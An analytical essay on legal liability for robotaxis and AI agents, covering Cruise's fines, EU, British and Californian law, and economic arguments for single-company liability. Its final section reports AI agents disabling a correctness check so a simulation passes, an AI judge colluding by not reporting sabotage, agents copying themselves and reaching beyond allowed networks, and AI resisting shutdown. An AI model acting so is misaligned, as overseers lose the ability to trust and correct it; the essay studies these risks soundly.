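All three fines were for failing to tell regulators what had happened. When Cruise employees met officials the day after the crash, they knew that the car had dragged the woman. According to Quinn Emanuel's investigation for the company, they tried to show the full video but had connection problems, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. The company also left it out of its first written reports to the federal regulator. The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution, and to drop the charge after three years if Cruise met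 its conditions.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's distinction between culpability, which concerns who deserves blame for a harm, and accountability, which concerns who can explain it. Cruise was fined for a failure of accountability, not for the collision detector's mistake or the wrong lane map. The permit was suspended partly because the department also considered the cars unsafe.

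Punishing concealment makes sense when a failure involves many components, because outsiders can trace the cause only if the company shares its records. But the fines came to about $2.1 million, at most about a quarter of the reported settlement. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more. General Motors, which owned Cruise and had put more than $10 billion into it, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

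### Europe treats software as a product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, passed in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

Under both directives, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to show that anyone was careless. The 1985 directive did not make clear whether software counted as a product. The new one explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs in the car or on a remote server. It exempts free open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

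A component can be a physical part, a program or a digital service that the product needs to work. One of the directive's examples of such a service is a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's maker.

Suppose a car enters a closed lane and injures its passenger, who loses €1 million. An outside map service had omitted the closure, and the planning software avoided a lane only if both the map and the perception system showed it as closed. If a court finds the carmaker, the software developer and the map service all liable, the passenger can collect the full €1 million from any of them. If the map service owes 30% but is bankrupt, the other two must cover its €300,000. The map service can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the car's design,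 such as the planning rule, rather than from its own data.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The directive removes this defence for defects that come from software updates under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If an update like Waymo's in August 2025 made a car unsafe, the company could not use this defence. An update that substantially changes a product can also make the product count as new, which may bring older cars under the new rules.

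The injured person will usually know far less than the company, so the directive makes the case easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

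The passenger in the example therefore doesn't have to identify the faulty component. Driving between the cones into a work zone might count as an obvious malfunction of the car as a whole.

A remote assistant's wrong answer is human work rather than software, so a claim over it would probably depend on national rules on employers' liability for their staff, not on the directive. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it does not compensate a city for an ambulance that arrives late. AIhub notes that the EU has withdrawn a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made some claims based on fault easier to prove.

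### Britain names the responsible companies in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every car that the government approves to drive itself to have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the car drives. If nobody in the car is ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown. One company can hold both roles.

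The system would make some disputes easier to settle. If two companies shared a service in London as Waymo and Uber do in Atlanta, residents and police would know which of them had to respond to a stranded car. But the companies' systems would still interact. If an operator's assistant gave a car a wrong answer and the car acted on it, the operator could be at fault for the answer and the authorised entity for software that relied on it.

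Compensation is handled separately, under an Act of 2018. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim can therefore be compensated while the companies are still arguing about the cause.

The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, with a more serious offence if someone is killed or badly hurt. That would cover conduct like Cruise's. Inspectors appointed under the Act investigate incidents without assigning blame, which should make employees more willing to talk. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for a similar choice, arguing that a report that avoids judging individuals gives later decision-makers too little guidance. Britain's arrangement still seems reasonable, because regulators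 and courts can pursue individuals and companies separately.

Much of this is not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027 and allow commercial pilots from spring 2026.

### California's notices to the company

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn. The car had no driver to ticket, so they could only inform the company. Texas had avoided this problem since 2017 by treating the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law.

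Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a robotaxi company, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the department can use it as evidence when deciding whether to restrict a permit. The same law lets emergency services send the company a message closing an area to its cars, and gives the company two minutes to direct them away. To comply, dispatch, routing and the cars must respond together, however the company has divided the work among them.

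Notices of traffic violations cover incidents that injure nobody, which liability law mostly doesn't cover. If a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, no one has an injury to sue over. But a notice records only what the car did. An illegal turn could come from the map, the planning software or a remote assistant's suggestion, so a regulator needs the company's records to find out whether five notices have a common cause.

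Complying with a federal vehicle safety standard does not protect a company from ordinary injury claims, which are mostly a matter of state law. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case and would limit states' power to set their own vehicle rules. The bill mainly concerns safety approval rather than who pays after a crash.

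| Law | Who answers | What someone must show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Makers of the product and of its defective components | Defect, harm and a causal link, with presumptions | Mistakes by staff; harm to public services |
| British Acts of 2018 and 2024 | Insurer pays the victim; authorised entity and operator answer to the regulator | For compensation, that the car caused the accident while driving itself | Shared failures of entity and operator; 2024 Act not fully in force |
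| California's notices | Company that runs the driving system | A traffic violation | No compensation and no automatic fine |

### Making one company liable for everything

A simpler rule would make the robotaxi company pay for all the harm its service causes, whichever component or supplier was at fault. Victims would have one company to sue and would not need to understand its software. The company could recover money from suppliers through its contracts.

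The rule also avoids a problem with dividing blame. Suppose crashes caused jointly by a robotaxi company and its map supplier cost $5 million a year, and the law charges each of them half. The robotaxi company could prevent the crashes for $3 million a year, and the supplier could for $4 million. Neither will act alone, because each would save only $2.5 million. They could agree to share the cost of prevention, but they would have to recognise the problem first. If the robotaxi company had to pay the full $5 million, it would spend the $3 million without needing an agreement.

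Dividing blame can also leave victims without full compensation. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash, in which a driver using its Autopilot driver-assistance system reached for a dropped phone. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the victims would have to seek the rest from the driver. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, but ordinary cases seldom include such an award.

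A company cannot tell from a bill for the full loss which component to change. Suppose a recurring type of crash costs it $5 million a year, and its engineers think the map and the planning software are equally likely to be the cause. Correcting either one costs $2 million a year, and the crashes stop only if the company corrects the one that causes them.

| Choice | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
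| Do nothing | $5 million |
| Correct one at random | $4.5 million |
| Correct both | $4 million |
| Find the cause, then correct it | $2 million plus the investigation |

The company should be willing to spend up to $2 million a year to find the cause. If it had to pay for only a fifth of the harm, doing nothing would cost it $1 million, and neither the investigation nor any correction would be worthwhile. Full liability therefore gives the company a reason to trace the failure, although its engineers still need logs and replays to do it.

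Managers could waste this advantage by charging the full cost of a crash to the component that failed last, which would create a moral crumple zone inside the company. If each crash reduced the planning team's budget, for example, its engineers would have a reason to blame perception and keep quiet about their own mistakes.

The rule also works only if the company can pay. Armour and Eidenmueller (2019), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, warn that companies could put automated operations in separate subsidiaries to avoid liability. Suppose a subsidiary has a 10% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and a precaution costing $300,000 a year would halve that chance. The precaution would save a company that can pay in full an average of $500,000 a year. It would save a subsidiary with only $2 million to lose an average of $100,000, so the subsidiary has no financial reason to buy it.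 Armour and Eidenmueller consider compulsory insurance, which helps because an insurer that has to pay the full $10 million can charge less to companies that take the precaution. They also consider making shareholders pay for harm in proportion to their holdings.

*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) proposes spreading liability more widely by presuming that everyone who helped develop, supply or use a technology is liable unless they can show that they had no duty of care. It also proposes recognising partial duties, so a depot worker who notices that cars keep returning with damaged sensors might have to report it but not find the cause. That would suit problems that start in one company and appear in another. But a small supplier that faces a share of every lawsuit may leave the market, and the paper acknowledges that its approach could discourage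 innovation.

On balance, holding one company liable and requiring it to carry insurance seems the best starting point for injuries. That company should keep the right to recover money from suppliers, who would otherwise have less reason to improve their components. It should also have to disclose records, because a company that pays for every proven harm has a strong motive to make harm hard to prove. Violations that harm no one need separate penalties.

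### Liability for AI agents

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that even a well-enforced liability rule does not deter an AI agent the way it deters a person. A human operator who considers a dangerous shortcut knows that it could end their career. An AI agent has no career to lose, and the organisation bears the consequences afterwards. Assigning liability for a failure is therefore different from preventing the action that causes it.

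In DeBardeleben's example, an agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation could make the program finish by switching off the check that shows the result is wrong. The proposed remedy is to separate the work, so that one agent suggests a change, another with different information reviews it, an approval step holds back sensitive changes, and an auditor later looks for a pattern of weakened checks. These roles must be independent in practice, and DeBardeleben cites a simulated case from Anthropic in which an AI judge declined to report an agent's sabotage because it shared the agent's objection to the work.

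A court has to know whose agent acted before it can order anyone to pay damages. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks an agent to improve its internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that authorised the connection.

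One proposal is a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which AI agents would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate linking the action to the corporation and so to its owners. The agents would need the corporation's money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have a reason to obey the law and to give authority only to other agents they could rely on.

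The certificate is the more convincing half of the proposal. A robotaxi company already knows who owns its dispatch software, but one that hires outside agents to negotiate with charging stations or handle complaints would benefit from a reliable record of who authorised what. The other half depends on agents responding to financial losses much as companies do. DeBardeleben warns that an AI system with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its defects or resist being shut down. An A-corp's assets might also be too small to cover the harm it caused, as with Armour and Eidenmueller's subsidiaries. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold the human owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, which again raises the question of what a person overseeing thousands of automated decisions should have noticed.
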